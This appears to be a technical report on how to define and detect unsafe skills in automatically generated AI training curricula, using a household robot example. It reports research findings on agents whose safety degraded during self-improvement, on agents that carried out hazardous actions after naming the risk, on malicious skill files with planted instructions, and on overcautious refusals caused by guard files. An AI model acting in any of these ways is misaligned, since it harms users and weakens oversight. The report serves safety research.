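# How to define an unsafe skill when an AI system's training tasks are generated automatically

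## How automatic curricula work and where a safety definition enters

An automatic curriculum is a sequence of training tasks that a program chooses or invents based on what a learning system can already do. Researchers use such curricula to train simulated robots, game-playing agents and, more recently, language models that write code, search the web and operate software. They do so mostly because reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful attempts, uses up tasks faster than people can write them, and a system learns little from a fixed set of tasks once it has mastered them. A program that writes tasks avoids both problems, but it also removes the person who would have read each task beforehand and noticed if one taught something dangerous. Developers therefore need a definition of "unsafe skill" that a machine can apply to tasks nobody foresaw.

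### The parts of the loop

Take a simulated household robot: an arm on wheels in a virtual flat, with a stove, a drawer of knives, a cupboard with a child lock and a simulated resident who walks about. The **generator** is the program that proposes what the robot practises next. The **learner** is the robot's control program, the thing that training changes. (With language models, one model often plays both roles.)

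A **task** is an environment together with a goal or reward and a rule for when an attempt ends. "Carry the cup to the sink within two minutes" becomes a task when combined with a kitchen, a cup and a way of scoring. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard formal description of an environment: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, a reward, and the partial view of the state that the agent receives.

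**Content** means the text, code and objects that make up a task, all of which can be inspected before training. A **skill** is what the learner can reliably do across a range of situations, whichever task taught it. A task can easily teach a skill that its content doesn't show. The content of "open the jammed cupboard" is a cupboard and a handle, but a robot trained on it might learn to get past any household latch, including child locks.

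The **archive** is the stored set of earlier tasks that the generator uses to build new ones. Some archived tasks are **stepping stones**, which means that solving them makes a later, harder task learnable. For example, learning to open a drawer might make it possible to learn to open the cupboard.

### OMNI-EPIC, step by step

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) implements a loop with all of these parts and includes the prompts. The learner is a small simulated robot modelled on R2D2, with six actions: four for moving and turning, one for jumping and one for doing nothing.

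The archive starts from three seed descriptions and can grow without limit. Each entry pairs an English description of a task with the program that runs it, and the archive includes both solved and failed tasks. To produce a new task, the system draws an entry at random and retrieves similar entries, five that the robot has learned and five that it has failed. It measures similarity by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed from texts so that related texts get similar lists. A large language model (Claude 3 Opus in the published runs) receives these examples and writes a description of the next task. Its instructions are to choose a task that is interesting and that the robot can learn, given what it can already do. For the household robot, a solved task of opening a drawer and a failed task of opening a child lock might lead to a new task of opening a cupboard with a loose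 catch.

Another model call turns the description into Python code. The code sets the starting positions, advances the physics, returns a reward at each step and determines when the attempt is over. If the code fails to run, the system sends the error message back to the model, up to five times. If the code still fails, the system discards it and requests another task.

A second model, GPT-4o, then compares the new task with the ten most similar ones in the archive and judges whether it is interesting. Under the prompt, a task is interesting if it meets at least one of five criteria: it is novel, creative or surprising, fun to watch, not too easy for the robot, or useful according to humans. The system discards the task if GPT-4o judges it uninteresting.

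If the answer is yes, training runs for two million simulated steps, which takes about an hour on two graphics processors. The robot starts with the policy (the learned control program) from the most similar solved task. A success detector, a short function that the model wrote together with the environment, then checks whether the robot completed the task as described. Solved tasks enter the archive, while unsolved ones go back for revision, perhaps with a simpler world or a different reward, and are archived as failures if the revision does not help.

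In the run that Faldor and colleagues show in most detail, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the filter rejected one. After the robot failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, the generator adapted by leaving boxes out of later platform tasks. The robot learned only 7 tasks when the researchers withheld the failed examples from the generator, and none when they removed the request for learnable tasks from the prompt. Training that reused old policies had a median success rate of 63.2%, compared with 36.8% for training each task from scratch.

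These are short runs from an academic laboratory. Faldor and colleagues also trained a separate specialist policy for each task and offer no evidence that these policies generalise. Their results therefore show that the robot mastered tasks, but don't establish how far it acquired skills in the sense defined above.

### POET, regret and Voyager

Earlier loops searched smaller spaces of tasks. POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer that Rui Wang and colleagues published in 2019, evolves environments and agents together and lets agents transfer what they learned in one environment to another. Its environments were obstacle courses, and its designers chose in advance which features could vary, such as the size and type of the obstacles. A person could have gone through that list and asked what harm any combination might teach, but nobody can do this for a generator that writes arbitrary code.

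Regret-based environment design ranks tasks by the gap between the best known return and the current agent's average return. If the household robot has once scored 90 points on clearing the table and usually scores 40, the regret is 50 and the task ranks higher. A related method tracks learning progress, the change in success rate over training. Both methods find tasks the agent can still learn from, but a large task space contains endlessly many of these, and most are pointless, such as kicking a ball into a goal from slightly different spots. To address this, *OMNI* (2023), OMNI-EPIC's predecessor, added a language model to judge which tasks people would find interesting. It outperformed both uniform sampling and learning progress alone.

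Voyager (2023) is a language-model agent that plays Minecraft. It proposes its own next goal and saves working solutions as code in a skill library, so that it can reuse them for later goals. Its archive therefore holds abilities as well as tasks. *Game On* (2024) adapted Voyager's curriculum prompt for a robot. The adapted prompt lists completed and failed tasks and tells the model to propose a next task that is not too hard and is ideally solvable by combining current skills. It sets the end point as a robot that has "mastered" its whole workspace.

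### Generated tasks for language-model agents

Since 2025 the same loop has spread to language models. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single model to propose programming puzzles and to solve them. A puzzle is a program, an input and an output with one of the three hidden, and a Python interpreter checks the answer. The proposer's reward depends on the solver's average success rate $p$ over several attempts:

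$$r = 1 - p \ \text{ if } 0 < p < 1, \qquad r = 0 \ \text{ if } p = 0 \text{ or } p = 1.$$

A puzzle that the solver solves one time in four receives a reward of 0.75, and a trivial or impossible one receives none. The reward depends on how learnable the puzzle is, regardless of its subject. A model can also gain skills well outside the content of its training tasks. Training on these coding puzzles raised the average mathematics scores of two 7-billion-parameter models by 10.9 and 15.2 points, although no puzzle was a mathematics exercise from the tests.

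Later work has changed both what proposers do and how they are rewarded. In *Search Self-play* (2025), the proposer writes questions for a web-searching agent and has to retrieve evidence for the answers. In *Explorer-Zero* (2026), the proposer first acts in the environment and then describes a task based on what it did. The state it reached becomes the success check. *CompassPlay* (2026) rewards the proposer according to whether a task would push the solver's parameters in the same direction as a set of reference problems would, which ties the curriculum to a capability the developers chose.

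Other teams mass-produce the environments. *AutoForge* (2025) starts from documentation for software tools. A language model uses it to work out what state an environment must track, then writes Python functions that change that state. *Agent World Model* (2026) released 1,000 such environments backed by databases, and *SynthTools* (2025) released 6,800, with 79,925 checkable tasks. One person reading the *SynthTools* tasks full time, at two minutes each, would need well over a year.

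The published system most like the household robot is an agent for video games and other virtual worlds, described in *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025). Google's Gemini model both set the agent's tasks and scored videos of its attempts from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. In ASKA, a game it had not trained on before, the agent at first succeeded on fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of training on its own attempts, it passed the threshold on all of them. When Gemini also invented the tasks and steered practice towards weak skills, the agent got far enough to build a shelter within an hour. The team also ran the practice and scoring part of the loop in photorealistic worlds generated by another model, Genie 3. There, practice in urban scenes improved the agent's performance on most of the test tasks in natural scenes.

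### What an operational definition is

An operational definition is a rule that gives the same answer whoever applies it. It specifies what to measure, how to measure it and what threshold to apply. OMNI-EPIC's generator prompt says the designs should "pose no harm to humans and align with human values and ethics", which does not meet this standard. Suppose the generator proposes that the household robot fetch a knife from the drawer while the resident is in the room. One careful reader would call that ordinary kitchen work and another would block it, and the instruction gives no way to decide between them.

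Robotics has a worked example for a different property. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *FATE*, wanted to stop a generator from proposing tasks that a robot cannot physically carry out, and gave "executable" an exact meaning. For a task $\tau$, let $\Phi_\tau$ be the set of control policies that complete it with a probability of at least $1-\epsilon$. The feasibility of the task is the share of that set among the policies from which training might start:

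$$\mu(\tau)=\int_{\Omega_\pi}\mathbb{I}(\theta\in\Phi_\tau)\,d\rho_{init}(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ is one policy, $\Omega_\pi$ the range of policies that the task setup allows and $\rho_{init}$ the distribution of starting points. A task counts as executable when $\mu(\tau)$ exceeds a fixed minimum.

Two features of this definition carry over to "unsafe". First, it is relative to a learner. One robot may be able to execute a task that another cannot, so the definition has to state which robot it means. Second, nobody can compute $\mu$ exactly. Wei and colleagues instead have a model inspect the scene for reachability, suitable objects, physical plausibility and fit with the robot's body, and then run a trial in simulation. The system therefore applies this substitute rather than the formula, and showing that the two agree requires separate evidence.

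Automatic detectors can disagree with people even about simple properties. Faldor and colleagues asked 50 people to watch videos of the robot and judge whether it had completed its task. The people agreed with the automatic success detector 72.7% of the time. Judging whether a skill is dangerous is harder than judging whether a robot crossed a bridge, so a first attempt at detecting dangerous skills is unlikely to do better.

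### Four points of action

A rule about unsafe skills can enter the loop at the generator's instructions, at the check on a proposed task, at the check on the trained learner, or at the archive.

**The generator's instructions** are the easiest of these to change, since that only means editing a prompt, but the generator may not follow them. Besides its sentence on harm, OMNI-EPIC's prompt states that the robot can push objects but cannot pick up or carry them, and it rules out tasks that need these abilities. Yet one of the generated tasks that Faldor and colleagues display, a construction-site clean-up, has the robot pick up 15 pieces of debris and take them to bins one at a time. The task's code then counts a piece as picked up when the robot touches it. The task therefore broke the prompt's rule, and its code did not match its description. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how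 often instructions fail.

**The check on a proposed task** comes after the code is written and before any training. OMNI-EPIC's judge of interestingness runs at this stage, as do FATE's inspection and trial run. The whole task can be read at this point, including the reward. In the clean-up task, the robot earns ten points for putting a piece of debris in the right bin and loses one for contact with a bulldozer or excavator. A reader of the code can see that the robot still gains points from a brief collision if it gets a brick delivered. The robot has not trained yet, so the skill itself cannot be examined.

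**The check on the trained learner** is the first point at which a skill can be observed. OMNI-EPIC's success detector runs at this stage and tests only the task just practised. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) argues for evaluation on separately specified tasks, because a curriculum steered by the learner's own successes can drift towards easier work without improving the ability the designers wanted.

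Safety is another reason to test the learner itself. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) collects reports of agents that became less safe as they modified themselves. In one case, the rate of unsafe completions on a safety benchmark rose from 39.5% to 55.3% for SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen. In another, experience gathered only on benign tasks made agents easier to attack on risky tasks later, so filtering out harmful tasks would not have caught the problem.

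A model's answers about an instruction are also weak evidence of how it will act when it controls a robot. *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting* (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in control of a robot arm on three household tasks, each with a named hazard. The model refused in none of the 15 trials and completed the harm in four. The sample is small and the tests did not involve a curriculum, but the setting is very close to the household robot's.

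**The archive** determines what the generator builds on. In OMNI-EPIC, an archived task can reappear as an example in later prompts, so a dangerous task, once admitted, can lead to more tasks like it. The policies learned on solved tasks also serve as starting points for later training. If the household robot learned to defeat the child lock in one task and the developers later deleted that task's text, a robot trained onward from its policy might still be able to do it. Absolute Zero admits tasks more permissively, storing every valid puzzle whether or not it earned the proposer any reward.

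### Whether published loops test for hazard

These systems check for novelty and learnability in various forms. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) defines an open-ended system as one whose products stay novel and learnable to an observer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, requires generated tasks to be solvable, diverse and matched to the model's current ability. Li and colleagues group the quality checks in use into correctness, diversity, complexity and fidelity. A task that teaches the household robot to disable a smoke alarm could pass all of these checks.

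The individual loops show this. OMNI-EPIC's generator prompt includes a sentence on harm, but its judge prompt does not, so nothing downstream enforces it. FATE's inspection covers physical feasibility, and SIMA 2's scoring rubric covers completing the task and avoiding unnecessary actions. Absolute Zero has a step called "program safety", but this is a list of forbidden Python packages, meant to protect the computer that runs the puzzles. Zhao and colleagues report that one of their Absolute Zero models, based on Llama 3.1, occasionally produced disturbing reasoning during training. They called this the "uh-oh moment" and left it to future work on safety-aware training.

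*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) describes SCOPE-Gen, a system for training computer-use agents that comes closest to including hazard in the task generator. It first writes an ordinary task and verifies that the scoring accepts a correct result and rejects faulty ones. Then it draws a hazard type and adds a visible risk of that type to the same environment, leaving the user's goal unchanged. In the household version, "put the pan on the stove" would be paired with a version where a towel lies on the burner. The pairs teach an agent to notice danger while it works, but they do not screen the curriculum, because the ordinary task enters the database as soon as its scoring passes verification, whatever it may teach. SCOPE-Gen also needs a set of hazard types to draw from, so it can only add dangers that someone has already named.

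Large training runs tend to handle safety in a separate part of training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a dedicated safety environment within reinforcement learning, with harmless, borderline and harmful requests from every category in the developers' usage policy. This environment trains the model to refuse the right things, but it doesn't address what the model learns from the coding and tool-use tasks in the rest of the run.

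None of these systems rejects a proposed task because of the skill it would teach. A system that does may well exist, in a company's private pipeline or elsewhere in a literature that grows every month. The *Cross-Scenario Survey* treats the broader problem as unsolved: whether a loop can preserve any safety property from cycle to cycle when no human input reaches its goals, feedback, updates or actions.

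## Choosing what to label: the content, the task or the skill

Before developers can write a rule that rejects tasks for what they teach, they have to decide whether "unsafe" describes a task's content, the whole task including its reward, or the skill the learner ends up with. The choice matters because a task with harmless content can teach a dangerous skill, and a task with alarming content can teach only a harmless one.

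### What the content shows

Content is the easiest of the three to check, because a language model can read a task description and its code in seconds, before any training begins. Some content is also dangerous whether or not a learner ever trains on it, such as code that would delete files on the computer running the simulation, or a text with working instructions for making a poison.

In most other cases, a task's content is only evidence of what the learner will pick up, and it can make a skill look more or less dangerous than it is. One task shown by Faldor and colleagues is titled "Destroy a tower of blocks". The robot has to topple ten one-metre cubes, and the code rewards it for lowering the tower. A filter for violent words might block this task, although the robot would only learn to push boxes over. In another task from the same run, the robot has to push a one-metre box against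 a two-metre wall, climb onto it and jump to the top of the wall. That description contains no words that a filter would flag, but a household robot with a similar skill could get past a stair gate or other barrier meant to keep it out of a room.

### What the reward adds

Two tasks with the same content can teach opposite skills if their rewards differ. Faldor and colleagues give the example of a robot, a ball and a moving target. The robot learns to strike the target if the code rewards hits, but learns to steer the ball around it if the code penalises contact. A label based only on the objects in the simulation would be the same for both tasks.

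A check on the task should examine the reward itself, because only the reward shapes what the robot learns, and the success test can be quite different. For the task "run forward", OMNI-EPIC's success test would check whether the robot has passed a certain point, while the reward would favour speed and leg movements that look like natural running. Suppose the household robot has to clear the table, and the success test counts plates in the sink. A reward for speed with no penalty for collisions would teach the robot to push past the resident, and the success test would not reveal the problem.

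Even a careful reading of the reward predicts only which behaviour will score well, not how far that behaviour will carry over to other situations. For example, Faldor and colleagues note that a robot trained with certain colours may do badly in an otherwise identical environment with different colours. A robot that can open only the red child lock it practised on has learned that task but hasn't gained much of a skill.

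### What only the skill shows

The skill determines what the robot could do in a real home, so a safety definition is ultimately about the skill. To find out whether the robot has it, developers have to test the trained robot in situations it has not practised, which someone has to choose. They can do this only after they have paid for the training and the policy exists. Testing is still necessary because inspecting the tasks does not reveal some effects of training, including the loss of safe behaviour that can follow training on entirely harmless tasks.

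One task can teach several skills, and many tasks can teach the same skill. The table shows four cases for the household robot.

| Case | Training task | What the content shows | What the robot may learn | What reveals the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming content, harmless skill | Cover a burning pan with its lid | Fire, a hot stove | To lower a flat object onto a target | A test of the trained robot, which finds no danger |
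| Harmless content, dangerous skill | Open a jammed cupboard | A cupboard and a handle | To work any household latch loose, including child locks | A test on latches it has not practised |
| Two harmless tasks, dangerous combination | Find a beeping toy; take the battery out of a torch | A toy and a torch | To find a smoke alarm and silence it | A test that calls for both skills |
| One environment, opposite rewards | Push a trolley along a hallway where the resident is walking, with points for avoiding contact or for making it | The same hallway both times | To keep clear of a moving person, or to run into one | The reward, before training |

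Relying on content can exclude useful tasks. A filter that blocks every mention of fire would also block the task that teaches the robot to put out a burning pan. Deleting a task is a weak remedy too, because even without the cupboard task, the robot could learn much the same thing from a stiff drawer or a stuck window.

The two hallway tasks are less distinct than the table suggests, because both rewards teach the robot to predict where a walking person will be a second later. A robot that has learned to avoid people has already learned part of what it would need to hit them, and brief retraining might be enough to turn one behaviour into the other. Faldor and colleagues reused policies between similar tasks but did not report a test with the reward reversed. The label "safe" on the avoidance task therefore covers the behaviour it rewards, but not what else the robot learns from it.

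### When harmless skills combine

In the smoke-alarm case, no single task or skill is unsafe on its own. The problem is more serious if a learner can combine skills it learned separately.

Generators routinely propose such combinations because a combination is often a little harder than its parts. In the run Faldor and colleagues describe, robots had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and a bridge with moving segments. The generator then proposed a bridge with both, and a robot learned to cross it, starting from the policy for the moving segments.

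Experiments have had mixed results on whether language models combine skills without such practice. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes work by Yuan and colleagues (2025), who trained models on individual functions such as $f$ and $g$ but withheld the combination $f(g(x))$. Later reinforcement learning helped the models acquire the unseen combination and use it in new settings. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports a less worrying result. Models trained only on single insertions or single deletions gained little or nothing on tasks that mixed the two, while models trained on mixed sequences improved on both mixed and single-step tasks. According to *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), models that already had the component skills needed less than a tenth of the combined-task data to start generalising.

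These results suggest that models do not reliably combine separate skills without practice at combining them, but that a little practice can be enough. All three results concern reasoning in language models, so applying them to robots is an extrapolation. If it holds, the task to watch for in the smoke-alarm case is one like "silence the beeping toy", which combines the two skills and looks as harmless as the tasks before it.

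This means that the label for a task has to depend on what the learner can already do. One way to write this down is to let $K$ be the learner's current skills and $\Delta(\tau,K)$ the skills that training on task $\tau$ would probably add. Let $D_1, D_2, \dots$ be sets of skills, each of which would together be sufficient for some named harm. The task needs attention if, for at least one $D_i$,

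$$D_i \subseteq K \cup \Delta(\tau,K) \quad\text{and}\quad D_i \not\subseteq K.$$

For the child lock, $D_i$ contains one skill. For the smoke alarm it contains two, and the condition applies to whichever the robot would learn second. If a developer blocked every such task, the robot could never change a battery, so it makes more sense to treat the condition as a signal to test the two skills together. Testing every pair is manageable. An archive of 200 skills contains 19,900 pairs, and one more skill adds only 200. The same archive contains 1.3 million sets of three, which is too many to test them all.

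Records of what each skill requires and changes would help narrow the search. *SCALAR* (2026) describes a system in which a language model records the preconditions and effects of each proposed skill. In a crafting game, for example, the preconditions for making a stone pickaxe refer to the effects of other skills. The system keeps a skill only if its effects are new and some chain of validated skills can meet its preconditions. SCALAR uses these records for planning, but a developer could also mark "smoke alarm silenced" as a dangerous effect and search for chains that lead to it. The search would miss any unrecorded effect.

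### Being able to and tending to

A skill, as used so far, is a capability. The household robot may be able to open a child lock but never do so unless asked. Its propensity is how often it opens one unprompted. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally describes capability as what a system can do and propensity as what it tends to do.

The two also behave differently when measured. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, start from a standard model of test results, in which the probability of success rises steadily with ability:

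$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(a(\theta-b)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ is the system's ability, $b$ the difficulty of the task, $a$ how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and $\sigma$ an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. A propensity can be too weak or too strong, so they multiply two such curves:

$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta-b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u-\theta)\big).$$

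Now $\theta$ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only when it lies between a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$. The factor $A$ scales the peak to 1. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value, at $15. A reckless system takes the 1% chance and an overcautious one takes the $10, so both choose badly. A household robot also needs a moderate level of caution, since it bumps into people if it has too little and never delivers the tea if it has too much.

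Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to push models from six families towards either end of four such scales. Propensities estimated on one set of questions predicted behaviour on other tasks, and capability and propensity together predicted results better than either alone. Romero and colleagues later extended the set to 28 propensities, including risk aversion and the need for power. They also asked a second language model to identify the range of propensity that each of 8,374 test questions was meant to suit. The model's answer matched the intended range exactly for 30.5% of the questions and came within one level at both ends for 83.2%. This accuracy is useful for research but rather loose for a gate that has to produce the same result every time.

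The word "unsafe" in "unsafe skill" should refer to the capability, because propensities can change. A prompt was enough to shift them in these experiments, and a different owner or further training could shift them too. A definition based on capability covers many ordinary skills, since a robot that can chop vegetables can also cut a person. Recording propensity separately helps developers judge how urgently a capability needs attention, without treating a week of good behavior as proof that the capability is absent.

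### Damage done while learning

Unsafe exploration is damage that a learner does while it practises. It can occur when the skill being learned is harmless, as when a real robot breaks thirty glasses while learning to carry them. A learner can also acquire a dangerous skill without doing any damage, as when a simulated robot learns to defeat child locks. Constrained curricula mainly address unsafe exploration, because they limit the damage done during training.

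The distinction is especially important for curricula that run in simulation. Breaking a virtual glass does no real damage, so the training record could show no accidents while the robot's skills grew steadily more dangerous. Conversely, a developer who sees many simulated collisions might wrongly reject a task that ends up teaching the robot to avoid them.

### Skills stored as files

The word "skill" has acquired another meaning since language-model agents became widespread. *OpenSkillRisk* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent skill as a package of instructions, code templates, resources and checks that an agent loads while it works, without changing the underlying model. A file of instructions for descaling the kettle, with a short script for the robot's arm, would be a skill in this sense.

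In this report, a skill file counts as content, and the skill is what the agent can reliably do with the file loaded. A developer can read the file before use and delete it afterwards, but can't do either with a skill that training has built into a policy. Voyager's skill library is an intermediate case, because the agent learns a procedure and then stores it in readable form.

*SkillHarness* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) defines a stored skill as unsafe if it contains at least one violation of a written safety policy. This is one of the few working definitions of an unsafe learned skill. The test policies for office software include rules to ask the user before certain actions and to give every new project "Internal" visibility. The definition is easy to apply, but it depends entirely on the policy, and it treats a minor breach of office rules the same as a serious one.

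SkillHarness is also a small automatic curriculum. A language model looks for gaps in the agent's library of skills and proposes goals to fill them, such as searching or sorting records. The agent attempts a goal on a website or in a desktop program. Another step extracts from the attempt action sequences that worked, lessons from failures, and "risk guards", which are conditions that must hold before the agent may reuse the skill. A guard might require the user's agreement before the agent submits a form.

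On a benchmark of office websites, 1 of the 46 skills that SkillHarness learned was unsafe (2.2%), compared with 17 of 39 (43.6%) for SkillWeaver and 12 of 16 (75.0%) for ASI. SkillWeaver, like SkillHarness, proposes its own goals, while ASI learns from successful attempts at set tasks. Chen and colleagues report a 57.1% reduction in the unsafe share, which matches the average drop in percentage points (41.4 against SkillWeaver and 72.8 against ASI). The relative drop is much larger, since SkillHarness's unsafe share is about a twentieth of SkillWeaver's.

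The counts are small, and the paper describes the grading as manual review in one place and as analysis by a language model in another. A bigger limitation is that SkillHarness drew its guards from the same policies that determined which skills counted as unsafe, and it stores no guards without a written policy. The result shows that a system can keep known violations out of its library when it is given the rules. It provides little evidence about dangers outside those rules, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that unfamiliar risks can still get past the guards.

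The system creates the guards from violations, or signs of violations, that it detects during practice, so some risky practice may make the stored skills safer. Taking that risk is reasonable on a test website but not with a real stove.

Skill files can also combine badly. Xie, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition*, paired files that only look things up with files that carry out actions, and measured whether the agent changed a simulated system in a harmful way. This almost never happened with single files, but it happened in 33.6% of trials when the agent used both. They calculate the risk of a sequence $\pi$ in a context $h$ as

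$$r_\pi(h) = a_\pi(h)\,q_\pi(h),$$

where $a_\pi(h)$ is the probability that the agent follows the sequence and $q_\pi(h)$ the probability of harm once it does. The factor $a_\pi(h)$ resembles a propensity, which a developer can lower with instructions, although the harmful sequence remains available.

*OpenSkillRisk* examines what happens when an agent is given a harmless request and a risky skill file. Liu and colleagues collected 175,891 English-language skill files from two public marketplaces, then used a scanner, language models and human review to narrow them down to 263 risky files. Of these, 139 are obviously malicious, and an agent should always refuse to follow their harmful instructions. The other 124 are dangerous only in some contexts. One file, for example, contains instructions for writing a guide from internal documents and sending it to an outside service, which is a leak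 unless the user has approved that service.

The researchers gave each file a realistic, harmless task and a sandbox with fake credentials and simulated services, then tested 15 combinations of model and agent software. An attempt at the dangerous action counted as unsafe even if the sandbox blocked it. The unsafe rate ranged from 17.11% for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code to 52.85% for Gemini 2.5 Pro in Gemini CLI. These are not rates for everyday use, because the researchers picked the files for their risks. Each combination also ran each task only once.

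The most relevant result for a definition is that the average rate of unsafe actions rose from 22.0% with the obviously malicious files to 35.6% with the context-dependent ones. Context-dependent files also seem to be far more common. Before the final sampling, a language model had classed 1,618 candidates as context-dependent and 161 as obviously malicious. A label based on the file alone would work for the obviously malicious minority but leave most cases undecided.

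Recognising a risk did not always prevent it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, running in Gemini CLI, reported the risk in 72.62% of cases, but in 7.98% of all runs the dangerous action went ahead even though the model had reported the risk. Liu and colleagues also wrote a guard file that tells agents what to look for. Loading it in advance cut Gemini 3 Flash's unsafe rate from 43.73% to 22.43%. But on a separate set of 40 harmless skills, preloading the guard made the tested agents overcautious in 22.5% of cases on average, compared with 1.88% when they could choose whether to load it.

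### Which unit to use

What to label should depend on the decision the label has to support. The content is the right thing to label when deciding whether a program is safe to run or a text is safe to store. When deciding whether to train on a proposed task, the label should also cover the reward and the learner's existing skills. Deciding whether to keep a policy, build further tasks on it or release it requires testing the skill. Skill files need one check when a developer installs them and another when an agent uses them, because the second check can take account of the request and what the user has authorised.

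How strict the early checks should be depends on the consequences of each kind of error. A false alarm before training usually means discarding one task, which the generator can replace with a few model calls. A missed danger wastes one round of training if a skill test follows, and may do far more damage if none does. Developers who test skills thoroughly can therefore use a lenient filter on tasks, while those who cannot test need a strict one and will lose more useful tasks.

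A check before training can justify rejecting a task, but it cannot show that the resulting skill is safe. In the jammed cupboard example, neither the content nor the reward gives the developers a reason to reject the task, so they train the robot. Before using its policy as the starting point for anything else, they test the robot on a child lock it has never seen.

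## Turning a hazard category into a testable criterion

A **hazard list** is a fixed set of named dangers that developers check tasks against. Its entries are usually phrases such as "physical harm" or "misuse of credentials". A person can interpret these phrases, but a training loop needs a criterion it can compute. For example, before developers test a household robot on an unfamiliar child lock, they have to decide which movements would count as getting past it and how to record them.

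### Six parts of a rule

A usable rule specifies an act, the person or thing affected, the conditions under which it counts, a measurement, a threshold and a default for unclear cases. The table fills in these parts for two hazards. The hot-pan rule is an illustration with invented limits. The credentials rule also has an invented default, but the rest follows a detector for computer-use agents in *Beyond Task Completion*.

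| Part | Physical harm: a hot pan | Misuse of credentials |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Carrying or holding a pan | Typing into a login form, or submitting it |
| Affected | The resident | An account that has nothing to do with the user's request |
| Conditions | The pan is above 60 °C and within 50 cm of the resident | The open page belongs to the unrelated login service |
| Measurement | Temperature and distance, logged at every step of the simulation | The page address and the agent's action, checked at every step |
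| Threshold | At most 1 test run in 200 | A single event |
| Default when unsure | A run with a gap in the log counts as a violation | An unreadable address counts as the login service |

Each part prevents a particular mistake. Without the temperature condition, the first rule would forbid carrying a cold pan. If the rule didn't specify an act, the robot would break it by standing still while the resident walked up to a pan on the stove.

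The threshold depends on the hazard. A single event is a sensible limit for an act that is never acceptable, while a rate suits a risk that no kitchen can eliminate. Checking a rate requires enough test runs. At 95% confidence, 50 runs without a violation are still compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%, and supporting a limit of 1 in 200 takes about 600 such runs.

Developers can easily forget the default because they tend to write rules with clear cases in mind. *TRUSS* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2027) describes a system that writes skill files for language-model agents, checks them against nine safety properties and revises them. If the relevant behaviour was not observed in testing, the system marks the property as unresolved and sends the file back for revision. A file that still has unresolved properties when the revision budget runs out stays uncertified, so a missing log does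 not count as a pass.

### What a task mentions and what the learner does

A definition by content depends on what a task mentions. For the hot pan, it might flag every task whose code contains a pan, a heat source and a person, even if the robot keeps the pan well away from everyone. A definition by behaviour, like both rules in the table, depends on what the learner does or which states it reaches. It requires logging the right quantities and covers only the situations that someone tested.

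Behavioural definitions also differ in whether they describe acts or states. A rule about acts, such as submitting a form, has to list them, and a learner may reach the same result in a way that is not listed. A rule about states, such as the distance between pan and resident, covers every way of reaching a given state but also includes changes that the robot did not cause.

In the TRUSS experiments, Zhang and colleagues compared checking a skill file's content with observing how an agent behaves when using it. They used 84 pairs of files, each with a clean file and a copy containing an added malicious instruction. A language model that judged the files directly found only 19.05% of the altered copies. Checking each file against detailed written criteria found 94.05%, and running an agent with the file in a sandbox raised this to 100% and removed the false alarms. The reported precision of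 the first two methods, 44.64% and 81.55%, may be accuracy instead, because the figures match 75 and 137 correct labels out of 168 files. If so, their precision was about 39% and 75%.

Most of the improvement in detection therefore came from better criteria rather than from watching behaviour. However, the benchmark favours methods that read the file, because the malicious instruction is always written somewhere in it, whereas a robot's trained policy contains no such text.

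Developers can also decide for each hazard whether to judge a skill by its content, its behaviour or both. TRUSS checks three of its nine properties from the file alone, including whether executable code comes from a trusted source. Two properties, such as whether the agent's report matches what happened, require a run, and the other four require both the file and a run.

### Penalties and limits

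Developers can use a behavioural rule to shape training as well as to judge its result. Unsupervised skill discovery, in which robots practise without a set task, encourages them to explore and move dynamically, so many of the skills they learn are too dangerous to use. In *Safety-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023), Kim, Kwon and colleagues added a safety critic, a learned function that can represent whatever constraints the developers choose. They used it to adjust the reward so that the robot learns to avoid unsafe states.

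Kim and colleagues tested the method on simulated manipulation tasks in which the robot controls the force it applies. A second stage of training then combined the skills to solve new tasks, and the robot satisfied the constraints even though this stage did not consider safety separately. On the project page, they add that a person can steer the robot safely by selecting and combining skills without further training. This is plausible for hazards that can be detected at a single moment, such as excessive force, because a sequence stays within the limit if every moment in it does. It is much less plausible for combinations such as the smoke-alarm case, in which neither skill breaks a constraint on its own.

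A penalty also puts a price on harm. In its simplest form, the robot's reward at step $t$ becomes

$$r'_t = r_t - \lambda c_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the ordinary reward, $c_t$ the cost of an unsafe state and $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty. If delivering the tea sooner earns 5 points and brushing past the resident costs 3, the robot gains 2 points by brushing past. A larger $\lambda$ removes this incentive, but if it is too large the robot may stay out of the kitchen altogether. *SLIM* (2024) uses several critics to combine objectives in skill discovery, including safety, and presents this as a way to avoid most of the effort of balancing rewards.

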